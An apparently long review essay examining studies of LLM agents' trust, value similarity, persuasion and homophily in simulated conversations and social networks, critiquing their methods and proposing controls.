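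The housing talks have a similar problem. Their opening line tells two strangers that they will live together, and people who buy a house together are usually close. In English, even agents with opposing values averaged 4.78 for closeness after discussing a house, compared with 2.31 after discussing hobbies. Sakamoto and colleagues take the higher ratings for housing as a sign that the topic can simulate how a relationship develops. But the opening line alone may explain the higher ratings, which researchers could test by asking agents for ratings as soon as they have read it.

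If values matter more as relationships deepen, the housing talks should also have produced larger gaps between identical and opposing pairs than the hobby talks. For English, the trust gap was larger after housing (2.45 points) than after hobbies (2.00), but the closeness gap was smaller (1.56 after housing and 3.54 after hobbies). The housing ratings were all so high that they left less room for a difference.

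Another explanation is that the ratings reflect how well the conversation went, which any reader could judge. Two security agents choosing a house will probably both raise concerns about its condition and agree often, while a stimulation agent and a tradition agent will argue. A rater with no values of its own would still rate the security agents higher if it recognised the agreement. The control is to have a model with no persona prompt read the finished transcript and answer the same questions about each agent. If its ratings matched the agents' own, the agents' values would have no effect at the rating stage.

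Identical pairs may agree simply because both agents run on the same model with the same prompt, which makes them likely to choose similar hobbies and describe them in similar words. The English closeness ratings for hobbies give this some support. They drop from 5.85 for identical pairs to 4.09 for same-group pairs, which is half the gap between identical and opposing values. Power and achievement are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, as are benevolence and universalism, so if the agents were responding to values alone, the ratings should not fall so sharply between identical and same-group pairs. Researchers could test this by pairing different models, or rewording one of the two prompts, and checking whether identical values still led to higher closeness ratings.

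Sakamoto and colleagues' explanation is that an agent's own value affects how it responds to its partner. In their experiment, however, the value in an agent's prompt shaped both what it wrote and how it rated, so the two influences cannot be separated. To isolate the effect on ratings, researchers could take a finished conversation between a tradition agent and a conformity agent, replace the tradition agent's persona with a hedonism persona, and ask for the ratings again. The transcript would be the same, so any change in the ratings would have to come from the rater's value.

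A persona does not always change how a model judges a text. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the personas of 391 British survey participants and had the models rank online comments by how convincing they were. The models tended to favour the same comments whichever persona they had, while the people disagreed with each other much more. Those personas were mostly demographic details and personality scores, so a single exaggerated value might well have more influence.

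The swap would still not show whether the ratings depend on taking part in the conversation. An agent that only reads the conversation might rate the other speaker exactly as the participant did. If so, "closeness" would be an odd name for the result, because the reader and the speaker would never have exchanged a word. If taking part does have an effect, participants and readers with the same persona would give different ratings.

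None of these controls measures perceived similarity, which predicts liking in people better than actual similarity does. In Atif and colleagues' simulated discussions of public issues, each agent had to infer its partner's values from what the partner had written and consider whether they matched its own before every reply. Doing the same in the hobby talks would draw the agents' attention to value similarity, which is what the experiment studies, so they should be asked about it after the trust ratings. Atif and colleagues also avoided small talk because they expected values to come up in it only rarely, which makes the size of the English hobby results surprising. Either the Osaka agents brought their values into talk about their pastimes, or something other than values made matching agents sound alike.

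In an earlier experiment, Göpfert, Johannes and colleagues (2024) had characters played by Llama 3 score their closeness to each other. *Social Connections between Large Language Model Agents* reports signs that one agent's score could affect the other's. The Osaka agents rated each other only after the conversation, which makes direct copying unlikely, but both ratings come from the same transcript, so an analysis should not treat them as independent.

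### Culture or weaker control in Japanese

Japanese agents gave higher average ratings than English ones for the basic values, and their ratings varied less. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest this reflects the emphasis on harmony and relationships in Japanese culture. The pattern resembles the finding that similarity affects liking less among Japanese people than among Canadians.

The results for agents with higher-order values are hard to reconcile with a cultural explanation for trust. Their average trust was 3.66 in English and 3.65 in Japanese for housing, and 3.17 and 3.16 for hobbies. If writing in Japanese made the model favour harmony, it should have done so for these agents as well. In Japanese, the gap between identical and opposing pairs was also two to three times as large for higher-order values as for basic values, although only the values in the prompts had changed. Pohl and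 colleagues mention, in discussing the Osaka study, that language made a difference with specific values but not with broad ones. Closeness is a partial exception, because among higher-order agents it was still higher in Japanese than in English, by 0.1 points for housing and 0.5 for hobbies.

Weaker control over the agents' values explains more of this. On the Japanese questionnaire, the model followed prompts for higher-order values better than prompts for basic values, and only the agents given higher-order values showed a steady fall in trust as similarity decreased.

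However, the sizes of these differences do not match well. Control of the basic values was about 15% lower in Japanese, while the trust gap was 70% smaller for housing and 76% smaller for hobbies. The Japanese agents may write too politely in conversation to show the values they endorse on a questionnaire. If so, culture could still play a role, through a writing habit that the model learned from Japanese text.

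The model may simply use a narrower part of the scale when it answers in Japanese. Closeness ratings in the Japanese housing talks averaged 5.83 with a standard deviation of only 0.52, so nearly all of them were 5, 6 or 7. For closeness in these talks, the correlation between the basic-value grid and the higher-order grid was just 0.30 and not statistically significant. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the structure of values may depend on cultural context, but the narrow range of ratings would also explain the low correlation, because it leaves little variation for the two grids to share.

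Researchers could test these explanations by translating the English transcripts into Japanese and having the model rate them with Japanese prompts and questions, then doing the reverse with the Japanese transcripts. If the large gaps still appeared in the transcripts originally written in English, the cause would be what the agents wrote, but if they appeared with the English questionnaire instead, the cause would be how the model answers questions. To study culture itself, researchers would do better to describe the agents as Japanese or American and keep the language constant.

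### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models, which may well give different numbers. Pohl and colleagues found that recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the neutral answer more often, and strong agreement or disagreement less often, than the people they were simulating. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family as the Osaka model, was partly an exception. A model that avoids extreme answers would produce smaller point gaps between matching and clashing agents, even if similarity still determined the order.

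The closest test on a newer model examined personality rather than values, and partner choice rather than conversation. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave a "host" agent a task and short descriptions of six possible partners. Five partners were each high on one of the five broad personality traits, and the sixth was average on all of them. The researchers told the host that all six were equally capable and asked it to choose one. The hosts and candidates all ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

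Wang and colleagues first had hosts without personalities make 150 choices of partner. These hosts picked the conscientious partner 69% of the time, the open one 22% and the anxious, vigilant one 9%, and never picked the extraverted, agreeable or average partner. These percentages measure each partner's general appeal for the tasks, which is the partner effect in the formula above. The researchers then gave the hosts personalities. In 225 further choices, hosts picked a partner like themselves 11% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

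Hosts without a personality are a fairer comparison than random choice, because even they never chose an extraverted or agreeable partner. If the hosts' personalities had made no difference, they would have picked a partner like themselves in 45 of the 225 choices (20%), but they did so in only 25. Conscientious hosts account for about 18 of this shortfall of 20, since they chose a conscientious partner only 29% of the time. They typically reasoned that they could already handle the planning and needed someone to supply ideas or catch mistakes. The finding that agents avoid similar partners therefore depends largely on one personality, and it probably reflects how they divided up work more than attraction.

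Wang and colleagues also ran a check that the Osaka experiment lacks. They had each personality write about everyday work situations, then had a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate the texts without being told which personality wrote them. Each of the five marked personalities scored higher on its own trait than the average personality did. The vigilant personality was also rated as highly conscientious, because it kept double-checking its work. A conversation partner could make a similar mistake about values and read a security agent's caution as respect for tradition.

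The results of the two experiments can both hold, because a host hiring a partner for a task has a reason to look for skills it lacks, while an agent that has just talked about hobbies isn't choosing anyone for a task. To find out which difference between the experiments matters, researchers could let the Claude hosts talk to the candidates before choosing, or ask the hosts to rate their trust in the candidates they turned down.

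## Whether agents' reports predict their behaviour

The Osaka experiment ended once the agents had rated each other, so no agent had to act on its rating. For example, an agent that gave its partner 5 out of 5 for trust never had to lend it money, take its advice or leave its work unchecked. Other researchers have compared what agents report with what they do next. The two often match in broad outline but differ in the details, though some of the differences come from how the researchers measured the reports or the behaviour.

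### From a survey answer to a conversation

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether an agent's survey answers predict how it behaves in conversation. They gave each agent an age, gender, region, type of neighbourhood and level of education, and gave some agents a mild or strong instruction to take one side of a topic. The nine topics ranged from "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" to "Immigration is a benefit to our country". Each agent first rated its preference, meaning its agreement with the statement, from 1 to 5. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people sway it, and its openness score was the number of times it said yes.

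The researchers then paired the agents. One agent opened by asking the other whether it agreed with the statement, and each could speak up to five times. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, scored their agreement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

With Gemma 3 12B, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same preference to 1.90 for pairs four points apart, so the survey answers helped predict how much agents agreed in conversation. But each agent had the same persona prompt during the survey and the conversation, so an agent told to "abhor Pepsi" could be consistent across the two just by following that instruction both times. The result also concerns agreement rather than attraction, since two agents can agree about taxes without trusting each other.

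Mooney and colleagues ran six tests on nine open models, which anyone can download. They used two tests to check for a broad trend and four to check narrower predictions from research on people.

| What the agents should do | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Agree less as their preferences move apart | 5 of 9 |
| Agree more as their openness scores rise | 7 of 9 |
| Take firmer positions when told to, so that allies agree more and opponents less | 1 of 9 |
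| Agree as readily over a shared dislike as over a shared liking | 0 of 9 |
| Agree equally on mild and divisive topics when their preferences match | 0 of 9 |
| Agree least when they are both opposed and closed-minded | 1 of 9 |

None of these models has more than 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The three largest passed both broad tests, while the three smallest, with about a billion parameters or fewer, had only one pass among them. The four narrower tests show no such trend, and the 12-billion-parameter model failed them all. The results provide little evidence about the far larger models that companies now deploy as agents.

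In the test of firm positions, a strong instruction to both agents raised agreement by 0.48 points when their preferences matched, as expected, but also by 0.20 points when their preferences were as far apart as possible. Mooney and colleagues take the second increase as a sign that agents drift toward agreement regardless of who they are supposed to be. That increase is small, though, and opponents with firm instructions still mostly disagreed. The test also appears to pool all nine topics, so the firm pairs and their comparison pairs may have discussed different mixes of topics.

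Pairs who both strongly endorsed a statement scored 4.8 for agreement, while pairs who both strongly rejected it scored 2.6. Among people, a shared dislike should unite as well as a shared liking does. The published sample conversations suggest that much of the difference comes from the judge model. In one, both agents preferred autumn to spring. The first said "Fall's the best" and the second replied "Absolutely not. Spring's just muddy and full of sneezes." The judge model scored their agreement at 2, although they held the same view. In another, both agents opposed immigration, one because it had hurt the economy and the other because it takes jobs from Americans, and the final score was 1.

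A likely explanation is that both agents were answering "no" to the opening question, and the judge mistook the second "no" for a reply to the first agent. The judge was given at most the last three statements from each speaker, so the question might not have been included. A third pair, who both rejected the claim that beaches are better than mountains, simply named mountains as their favourite and scored 5. If the judge often made this mistake, the true agreement between like-minded pairs was higher than 3.76 and the effect of the preference gap was larger than reported. The mistake could also explain part of the difference between mild and divisive topics, which was greatest among pairs who shared a dislike.

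The openness score is also flawed, because it counts every yes as openness. Seven of the nine questions are about giving way to others, but the other two ask whether the agent is comfortable disagreeing and whether it stands firm on well-researched decisions. A completely stubborn agent would score 2 and a completely pliable one 7, and an agent could score 9 only by claiming to be both. Two agents in the published samples scored 9. One of them had fully agreed on the survey that beaches are better than mountains, then told its partner that mountains were "more my thing". This agent did contradict its survey answer, perhaps because it tended to say yes to whatever it read.

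*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a similar gap between the personality traits models report and how they behave. It compared models' self-reported traits with their performance on tasks that those traits should affect in people. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

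### Stated trust and trusting behaviour

Buyl and colleagues, who found that a friendly conversation can raise the trust a model reports, also compared their three models' questionnaire answers with two kinds of behaviour. They tried to build trust in three ways. They gave the partner one of eight instructions, such as to use humour or offer help, inserted one of six prewritten conversations, or described a relationship in the agent's system prompt, for example by calling the partner a long-time collaborator. They used each of five such descriptions both alone and with a conversation, bringing the total to 24 variants.

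The questionnaire has separate questions on dependability, predictability and faith (feeling secure about the partner in new situations). In the investment games, the agent had a budget of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 and chose how much to send to its partner. The partner would receive a multiple of that sum and could send some back. In the persuasion tests, the partner argued against the agent's usual answer to a question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere or which of two politicians had done more good. The researchers recorded how often the agent changed its answer. They used the same argument for each question in every variant, so a more trusting agent did not hear a better argument.

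Every score is a difference from the control condition, in which the model answers the same question with no system prompt or earlier conversation. Without this comparison, if a model gave everyone high trust ratings, the conversation would seem to have raised them. However, one dependability question already received a high rating in the control, so its score had little room to rise.

The control does not show whether friendliness caused the effect. Testing that would require a conversation of the same length that was dull or purely practical. Partners with no instructions on how to build rapport had about as much effect as partners told to show empathy or use humour, so perhaps almost any conversation would have worked.

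Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 variants on each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A negative correlation means that variants ranking high on one measure tended to rank low on the other.

| Measures compared | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Parts of the questionnaire with each other | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Investment games with each other | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| The two persuasion tests | 0.88 |
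| Questionnaire with investment | −0.54 to −0.04 |
| Questionnaire with persuasion | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| Investment with persuasion | −0.26 to −0.04 |

They conclude that asking LLMs about their trust can be misleading and that researchers may learn more by measuring behaviour. Fourteen of the 15 correlations between the questionnaire and behaviour are negative. But with 24 variants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.4 in either direction to be statistically significant, and only two of the 15 are. Both involve the $1,000 game, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for making 15 comparisons. The data are good evidence against a strong positive relation between stated trust and trusting behaviour, but weak evidence for a negative one.

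The correlations also compare ways of building trust, not individual agents. The researchers averaged each variant over the three models before ranking it, so the correlations cannot show whether agents that report more trust than others also invest more. The table averages the published results by type of trust-building and gives the change from the control in percentage points. It shows where the strongest negative correlation, between faith and the $1,000 game, mostly comes from. The last column covers the yes-or-no questions, such as the one about the moon.

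| How the researchers built trust | Faith | Share of $1,000 sent | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | +10.5 | −2.9 | +17.1 |
| Prewritten conversation | +8.8 | +4.5 | +13.0 |
| System prompt | +3.3 | +10.0 | +11.9 |
| System prompt and conversation | +10.0 | −0.2 | +21.0 |

Conversation raised agents' stated faith but not their investment, while a line in the system prompt raised investment but not stated faith. This difference accounts for much of the negative correlation between faith and investment. Within each method, the correlation ranges from about −0.4 to 0, but each method has only five to eight variants, too few to support a conclusion.

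The table also shows that all four methods raised both stated faith and the number of changed answers above the control. The correlations don't reflect this because they compare the 24 variants only with each other and leave out the control. A rise in an agent's faith score is therefore some evidence that a partner has been making it easier to persuade, but the size of the rise doesn't show how persuadable the agent has become.

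Investment and persuasion also were not positively correlated with each other, though they should have been if both measured one underlying level of trust. An agent can change its answer because it trusts its partner, because it was unsure to begin with, or because it tends to give in. The amount it sends in a game with imaginary money may depend mostly on how it interprets the rules. The study therefore has no clear standard of real trust against which to judge the questionnaire.

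### The same dispute about people

Researchers have argued for decades over whether questionnaires measure people's trust. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, cite a 2000 study by the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues as finding that attitudes on a questionnaire do not predict behaviour. Buyl and colleagues note that research on people has reached conflicting conclusions. An agent whose ratings don't match its actions may therefore still resemble a person, and a faithful simulation of people might even need to reproduce the mismatch.

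In 2024, Bo and colleagues tested whether eight models' stated trust matched their bets. They asked each model to rate its trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. Every model rated the human higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The models then saw ten past predictions from each source, along with the correct outcomes, and had to bet on one source. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often. In the student performance task, they bet on it 70% of the time.

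These two results only partly conflict, since a model can trust doctors in general and still bet against a particular doctor with a poor record. But the models often bet on the algorithm when its record was clearly worse, which neither their ratings nor the evidence can justify. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average ratings for humans and algorithms were now nearly equal, and the bets followed the track records much more closely. The ratings now favoured algorithms slightly more than the bets did, reversing the earlier pattern. Buyl and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and its contemporaries may also not hold for newer models.

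Models also predict their own characters' behaviour inconsistently. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three models how a trait such as age or openness affects a person's trust. They then had each model play 50 characters, who each decided how much of $10 to send to a stranger. The median correlation between the predicted and actual order of the amounts sent ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. The models always predicted the order correctly for openness to experience. But when predicting dollar amounts, they overestimated the share of the variation that openness would explain by more than 50 percentage points. A model can apparently predict the direction of a trait's effect correctly and still play its characters as much more alike than it predicted.

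### Giving agents their own trust scores

Unlike in the studies described so far, the agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) could see their earlier ratings of other agents when they acted. Five agents negotiated over the terms of a project, such as its budget and location, and needed four votes to pass a deal. One agent secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same agents played 20 games, and after each one they gave every other agent a trust score from 0 to 1. They carried only these scores into the next game and could not see transcripts of earlier ones.

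The scores were fairly accurate. By the fifth game, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82% of assessments. The scores also correlated with how agents voted. Among proposals that were better for the voter than no deal, agents accepted those from partners they trusted 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from partners they distrusted. Some of this difference may have come from the proposals themselves, since most of the proposals from distrusted partners came from the saboteur.

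Even so, the scores alone did not produce more deals. In one version of the game, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal 45.5% of the time without trust scores, and between 35.5% and 45% of the time with scores but no advice on using them, depending on how they had calculated the scores. When the researchers added instructions on how to weigh the scores in proposals and votes, the rate rose to between 61.5% and 66%. The instructions alone were not enough, because the rate was only 49% when every score was fixed at 0.5. In a version with more stubborn negotiators, the gain from the instructions was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but did not benefit significantly from the instructions in either version.

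Trust ratings can therefore contain information about a partner, and agents can act on them, but a model may need to be told how to use them. Sarker and colleagues' agents had also watched their partners vote and bargain, which is much better evidence than a conversation about hobbies.

The Osaka agents could be given a similar test, in which each decides after the conversation how much of a budget to send to its partner. The researcher should ask for the trust rating before the decision in half of the runs and after it in the other half, since an agent that has just given a high rating may send more money to be consistent. If agents with matching values gave higher ratings but did not send more, the similarity effect would be limited to the questionnaire.

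### Similar personas and persuasion

People are thought to listen more to those who resemble them, so persuasion is another way to test whether similarity affects behaviour. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis from Eindhoven, tested this with nine models of up to 14 billion parameters. Roy wrote 18 personas with attributes such as age, profession, religion and political leaning, and sorted them into three groups of six. Personas in the first group had almost nothing in common, those in the second shared about half of their attributes, and those in the third shared about 90%. One persona wrote an argument about a tweet on the war in Ukraine, and another from the same group read it. Roy asked the reader five questions before and after to measure how far its belief in the tweet's claim had shifted.

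The average shift was only about 1.6% larger in the most similar group than in the least similar, and it did not rise steadily with similarity for every model. With the smallest Qwen model as the writer, the shift peaked in the middle group and then fell. For Llama, Mistral and Phi-3, it rose from the first group to the second and then levelled off or dipped slightly. DeepSeek's shift barely changed, from 0.129 to 0.131. Roy reads the overall pattern as support for the idea that similarity aids persuasion, and suggests that only some models adapt their arguments to common ground.

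Such small differences are weak evidence for that explanation. Each group contained different personas, and several in the most similar group were Japanese software engineers of about 30. If a model plays software engineers as slightly easier to persuade than fishermen or social workers, the groups will differ even if similarity has no effect. A better test would keep the reader the same and change only the writer.

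The measure also ignores the direction of the shift, so an argument that pushes the reader further away counts as no less persuasive than one that wins the reader over. Averaging the two could easily create or hide a dip in the middle.

How far the reader's beliefs shifted depended far more on which model played the reader than on similarity. The average shift was about 0.25 for Phi-3-mini and about 0.04 for DeepSeek. For a marketplace operator worried about manipulation, the choice of model would therefore matter much more than whether the personas match.

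### How trained agreeableness could hide a similarity effect

After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually trains it further to be helpful and pleasant. *The Personality Illusion* found that models with this further training describe themselves as more agreeable than models without it. They may also behave more generously. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) had chatbots from late 2023 play investment games much like those described above. With no persona, ChatGPT-4 showed more trust, and returned more when trusted, than the human players did.

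Agreeableness could raise every rating by the same amount, which would leave the gap between matching and clashing pairs unchanged unless some ratings reached the top of the scale. Suppose matching pairs would give 4.4 out of 5 and clashing pairs 2.4, and agreeableness adds a point to each. The clashing pairs' ratings rise to 3.4, but the matching pairs' can only rise to 5, so the gap shrinks from 2.0 to 1.6.

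The gap also shrinks if training pulls each rating toward a friendly default. If r is the rating an agent would otherwise give, d is the default and w is the strength of the pull from 0 to 1, the new rating is:

r′ = (1 − w)r + wd

With a default of 4.5 and a pull of 0.5, the ratings of 4.4 and 2.4 become 4.45 and 3.45. The gap between them halves from 2.0 to 1.0. In general, a pull of w shrinks the gap to (1 − w) times its original size. A researcher could then conclude that similarity has little effect on the agents, when the model just tends to avoid giving anyone a low rating.

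In one Grok condition of Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, the agents chose their own criteria for trust and had no advice on using the scores. Over the 20 games, they raised their trust in everyone, including the saboteur, whose score ended at 0.62. The gap between the saboteur and the honest agents was only 0.25. With advice, it widened to 0.45.

Agreeableness can also affect the conversation itself. If an agent that is supposed to value tradition politely praises its partner's skydiving, the transcript contains less conflict for either agent to react to. Mooney and colleagues gave some agents firm instructions partly to counteract this agreeableness.

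A strong persona prompt can overcome at least some of the chatbots' tendency toward friendliness. When Ou and colleagues told the chatbots to play selfish characters, all of them showed less trust than the human players. The English-speaking Osaka agents rated their trust in partners with opposing values at about 2 out of 5, so any tendency toward friendliness must have been weak there. The Japanese averages, all between 3.2 and 4.2, look more consistent with such a tendency.

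*Trust Between AI Agents* offers a way to remove this bias. It compares how often an agent pays to check its partner's work with how often the same agent does so when it has no memory of the partner. An agent too agreeable to check much will check rarely in both cases, so the comparison cancels out its general habit. Researchers could make the same comparison for agents with matching and clashing values, without asking them how much they trust each other.

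## Whom AI agents choose to connect with

The Osaka group gave each agent a single partner to rate. Researchers have also studied how agents choose among many candidates, such as when an agent can make only five friends among 49 others. They have studied these choices in simulations, where agents pick from written profiles, and on social media sites whose users are all AI agents.

Having agents choose among alternatives also limits the effect of a model's agreeableness. *Swipe Left, or Right?* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Chicago, simulated a dating app with 760 agents based on real dating profiles. Models tend to say yes when they see one candidate at a time, so Li showed each agent a batch of candidates and had it pick one or reject them all. Education was the best predictor of a candidate's success across demographic groups. This reflects general appeal rather than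 similarity, so studies of how similarity affects agents' choices have to measure the two separately.

### Assortativity

Assortativity measures how far links join agents of the same type, after allowing for how many links each type makes and receives. If s is the share of links that join agents of the same type, and e is the share that chance would produce, then:

R = (s − e) / (1 − e)

R is 1 if every link joins two agents of the same type and 0 if type makes no difference. It is negative if agents tend to link to agents of other types, a tendency network researchers call heterophily.

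Suppose three power agents and three universalism agents make ten links, each running from the agent that chooses to the agent it chooses.

| | To a power agent | To a universalism agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a power agent | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| From a universalism agent | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Seven of the ten links join agents of the same type, so s is 0.7. Power agents make 50% of the links and receive 60%, so by chance 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of all links would join two power agents. Universalism agents make the other 50% and receive 40%, so 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 would join two universalism agents. The sum of these shares, e, is 0.5, so R is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

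If all six agents chose only universalism agents, half of the links would still join two agents of the same type. But universalism agents would receive every link, so e would also be 0.5 and R would be 0. A preference for kind partners therefore doesn't count as homophily if all the agents share it.

### Picking friends from a list

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs*, gave each of 50 agents a hobby, a favourite colour and a US location, each picked at random from three options. Each agent saw its own profile and those of all the agents it was not yet connected to, and chose up to five of them as friends. They tested four models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and described the setting as a school, a workplace or a community. With every model, agents who shared a hobby, a favourite colour or a location were connected more often than expected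 by chance (positive assortativity for each attribute).

A shared favourite colour influenced the agents' choices about as much as a shared hobby, although a shared hobby gives two people something to do together. Papachristou and Yuan compare this to experiments in which people favour members of their own group even when the grouping is arbitrary. When they added a lucky number from 0 to 9 to the profiles, it had a weaker effect, which they interpret as the models giving it less consideration.

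A simpler explanation is that the models counted matching entries. They would then treat colour and hobby alike but appear to neglect lucky numbers, because only about five of the other 49 agents share an agent's number, while about 16 share its hobby. If every agent chose the five others with the most matches, assortativity would be roughly 0.6 for hobby and 0.25 for lucky number, even though each match counted equally. Giving the lucky number only three options would make the comparison fair.

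The profiles also listed every similarity side by side, much as Byrne's forged surveys did, so these choices don't show whether a model would discover a similarity in conversation.

Papachristou and Yuan also used profiles from real friendship networks at American colleges, taken from Facebook. An agent playing a student saw the profiles and existing connections of 15 candidates and chose one. The researchers estimated how much the choices depended on similarity, on the candidate's popularity and on shared friends. Separating the three is important because friends of friends are often similar, so an agent that looked only for shared friends would often choose similar candidates anyway.

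Similarity usually had the largest weight, but that weight varied widely between models. For the Caltech network, it was 2.43 with Llama 3 70B, 2.13 with GPT-4o mini and 0.65 with GPT-3.5. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 0.55, the same as the weight on shared friends.

The preference reversed in a company network, where agents playing managers and subordinates tended to choose someone of the other rank. Papachristou and Yuan explain this by career prospects, since a subordinate gains more from knowing a manager. Similarly, the Claude hosts that passed over conscientious partners like themselves wanted partners with skills they lacked. In both cases, the purpose of the link seems to matter more than any general liking for similar partners.

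### Values and social status

Sociologists distinguish homophily based on status, such as age or education, from homophily based on values. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) compared the two by growing networks from 4 agents to 1,500. Each new agent saw 10 or 50 random members and chose two, three or five to connect with. It knew how many connections each member had and one attribute of that member. Each simulation used the same attribute throughout. The status attributes included age, gender and education. The value attributes were political orientation (liberal or conservative) and religious practice (practising or not).

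Politics and religion split the networks into separate groups the most, while age and gender changed them more gradually. This fits the idea that shared values attract agents more than shared status does. But two liberals can rank Schwartz's ten values quite differently, so shared politics may not mean shared values. When politics was tested, a newcomer knew only its own politics and the other members' politics and popularity. The design therefore shows how strongly each attribute works alone, which may differ from its influence in a full profile.

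The researchers chose the attributes partly by asking ten models which traits people usually consider when looking for similar others. The models could evidently describe human homophily, so they may have followed that description when picking friends.

### Do models exaggerate political sorting?

In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026), Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues build on a 2025 study by Serina Chang and colleagues. They report that the models in that study produced networks with a realistic structure but more political homophily than data on people show. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Hashemi and Macy compare Chang's figures with figures for people and with their own from Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X where every user is an LLM agent.

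| Network | Same-group ratio | Cross-group ratio | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.40 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Chang and colleagues' simulated network | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Chirper.ai | 1.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The same-group ratio is the number of links within political groups divided by the number expected by chance. The cross-group ratio is the same measure for links between groups. By both ratios, Chang's simulated network is more politically sorted than the human network, but its assortativity is much lower.

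The two ratios are hard to reconcile with the assortativity of 0.21. They imply that about 83% of the simulated links were within a group, compared with about 49% expected by chance. Assortativity should then be near 0.66, unless one side made and received most of the links. The finding that models exaggerate political homophily therefore rests on the ratios, and it is unclear how much to rely on the assortativity figure.

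The cross-group ratio of 0.34 and the assortativity of 0.13 reported for Chirper.ai can plausibly be reconciled. Hashemi and Macy compared 1,678 liberal agents with 310 conservative ones. If all of them had followed each other at random, about 26% of links would have been between a liberal and a conservative. The ratio of 0.34 means that only about 9% were. Liberals made up 84% of the agents. If they also made up about 94% of followers and of followed accounts, counted once per link, assortativity would be close to 0.13. Most of the apparent sorting would then come from liberal agents being more active and more popular, and only a small part from agents preferring their own side.

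### How the request changes the network

Kilaru and colleagues tested how far the result depends on the way researchers ask for it. They kept the same 50 American personas throughout, each with a gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion, political party and set of interests. They then generated 192 networks with three sizes of GPT-4.1, using four methods:

- **Sequential:** each persona chooses friends from the whole list.
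- **Local:** each persona chooses from 12 random candidates.
- **Iterative:** the model revises the network over three rounds, taking existing links into account.
- **Global:** the model writes out the whole network in one answer.

The party ratio was usually the highest of the six with the first three methods, but with the global method the age ratio usually exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model scanning 50 profiles at once focuses on details that are easy to read, such as age.

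The ratios are safer for comparing methods than for comparing attributes, as Kilaru and colleagues acknowledge. With the global method, the ratio was 2.11 for shared interests and 1.61 for party. But two random personas share interests 4.6% of the time, so a ratio of 2.11 means that about 10% of links joined personas with shared interests. The personas included 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, so random links would stay within a party 49% of the time, and a ratio of 1.61 means that about 79% of links did. Even if every link had stayed within a party, the ratio would have been about 2.04.

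Translating the prompts into Spanish, Hindi or Japanese hardly affected political sorting. The party ratio stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 (77% to 88% of links). Sorting by religion was much more sensitive to language, and its ratio reached 1.74 with Hindi prompts and the global method. Japanese prompts made age more important. In the Osaka dialogues, switching to Japanese mostly shrank the effect of similarity, while here changing the language also altered which similarities mattered. Each combination of conditions had only two networks, so the smaller differences could be noise.

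The researchers also told the models that the personas lived in India, Japan or Brazil. This changed how well connected the networks were, but the personas were still American Republicans and Democrats, so the results are weak evidence about friendship in those countries.

Model size also affected which links formed. Networks from the full GPT-4.1 and its mini version differed on about 9% to 10% of all possible links, while those from the smallest version, nano, differed from the other two on 19% to 24%. Kilaru and colleagues conclude that mini may be a reasonable substitute for the full model. However, most possible links don't exist in any of these networks, so two networks can agree on most pairs without having many friendships in common. Whether a 10% difference is small therefore depends on how many links the method produces. The global method produced only 5.6% of possible links, and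 two unrelated networks that sparse would differ on only about 11%. The iterative method produced 18%, and unrelated networks with that many links would differ on about 30%.

Exaggerated sorting could also distort how opinions change after the links form. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), the researchers set the level of homophily themselves and observed the effect on agents' opinions. High homophily reduced agents' exposure to opposing opinions and could keep the population divided. If a model chose the links in a simulation of public debate, disagreements might therefore last longer than they would among people.

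### A year on Chirper.ai

On Chirper.ai, a person writes a short description of an agent, which then runs without further human control. It can post, reply, search for posts and follow other agents, and it has a memory of its past activity. Unlike the simulations, the platform shows what agents do over many months, and the agents can learn about each other from posts as well as descriptions.

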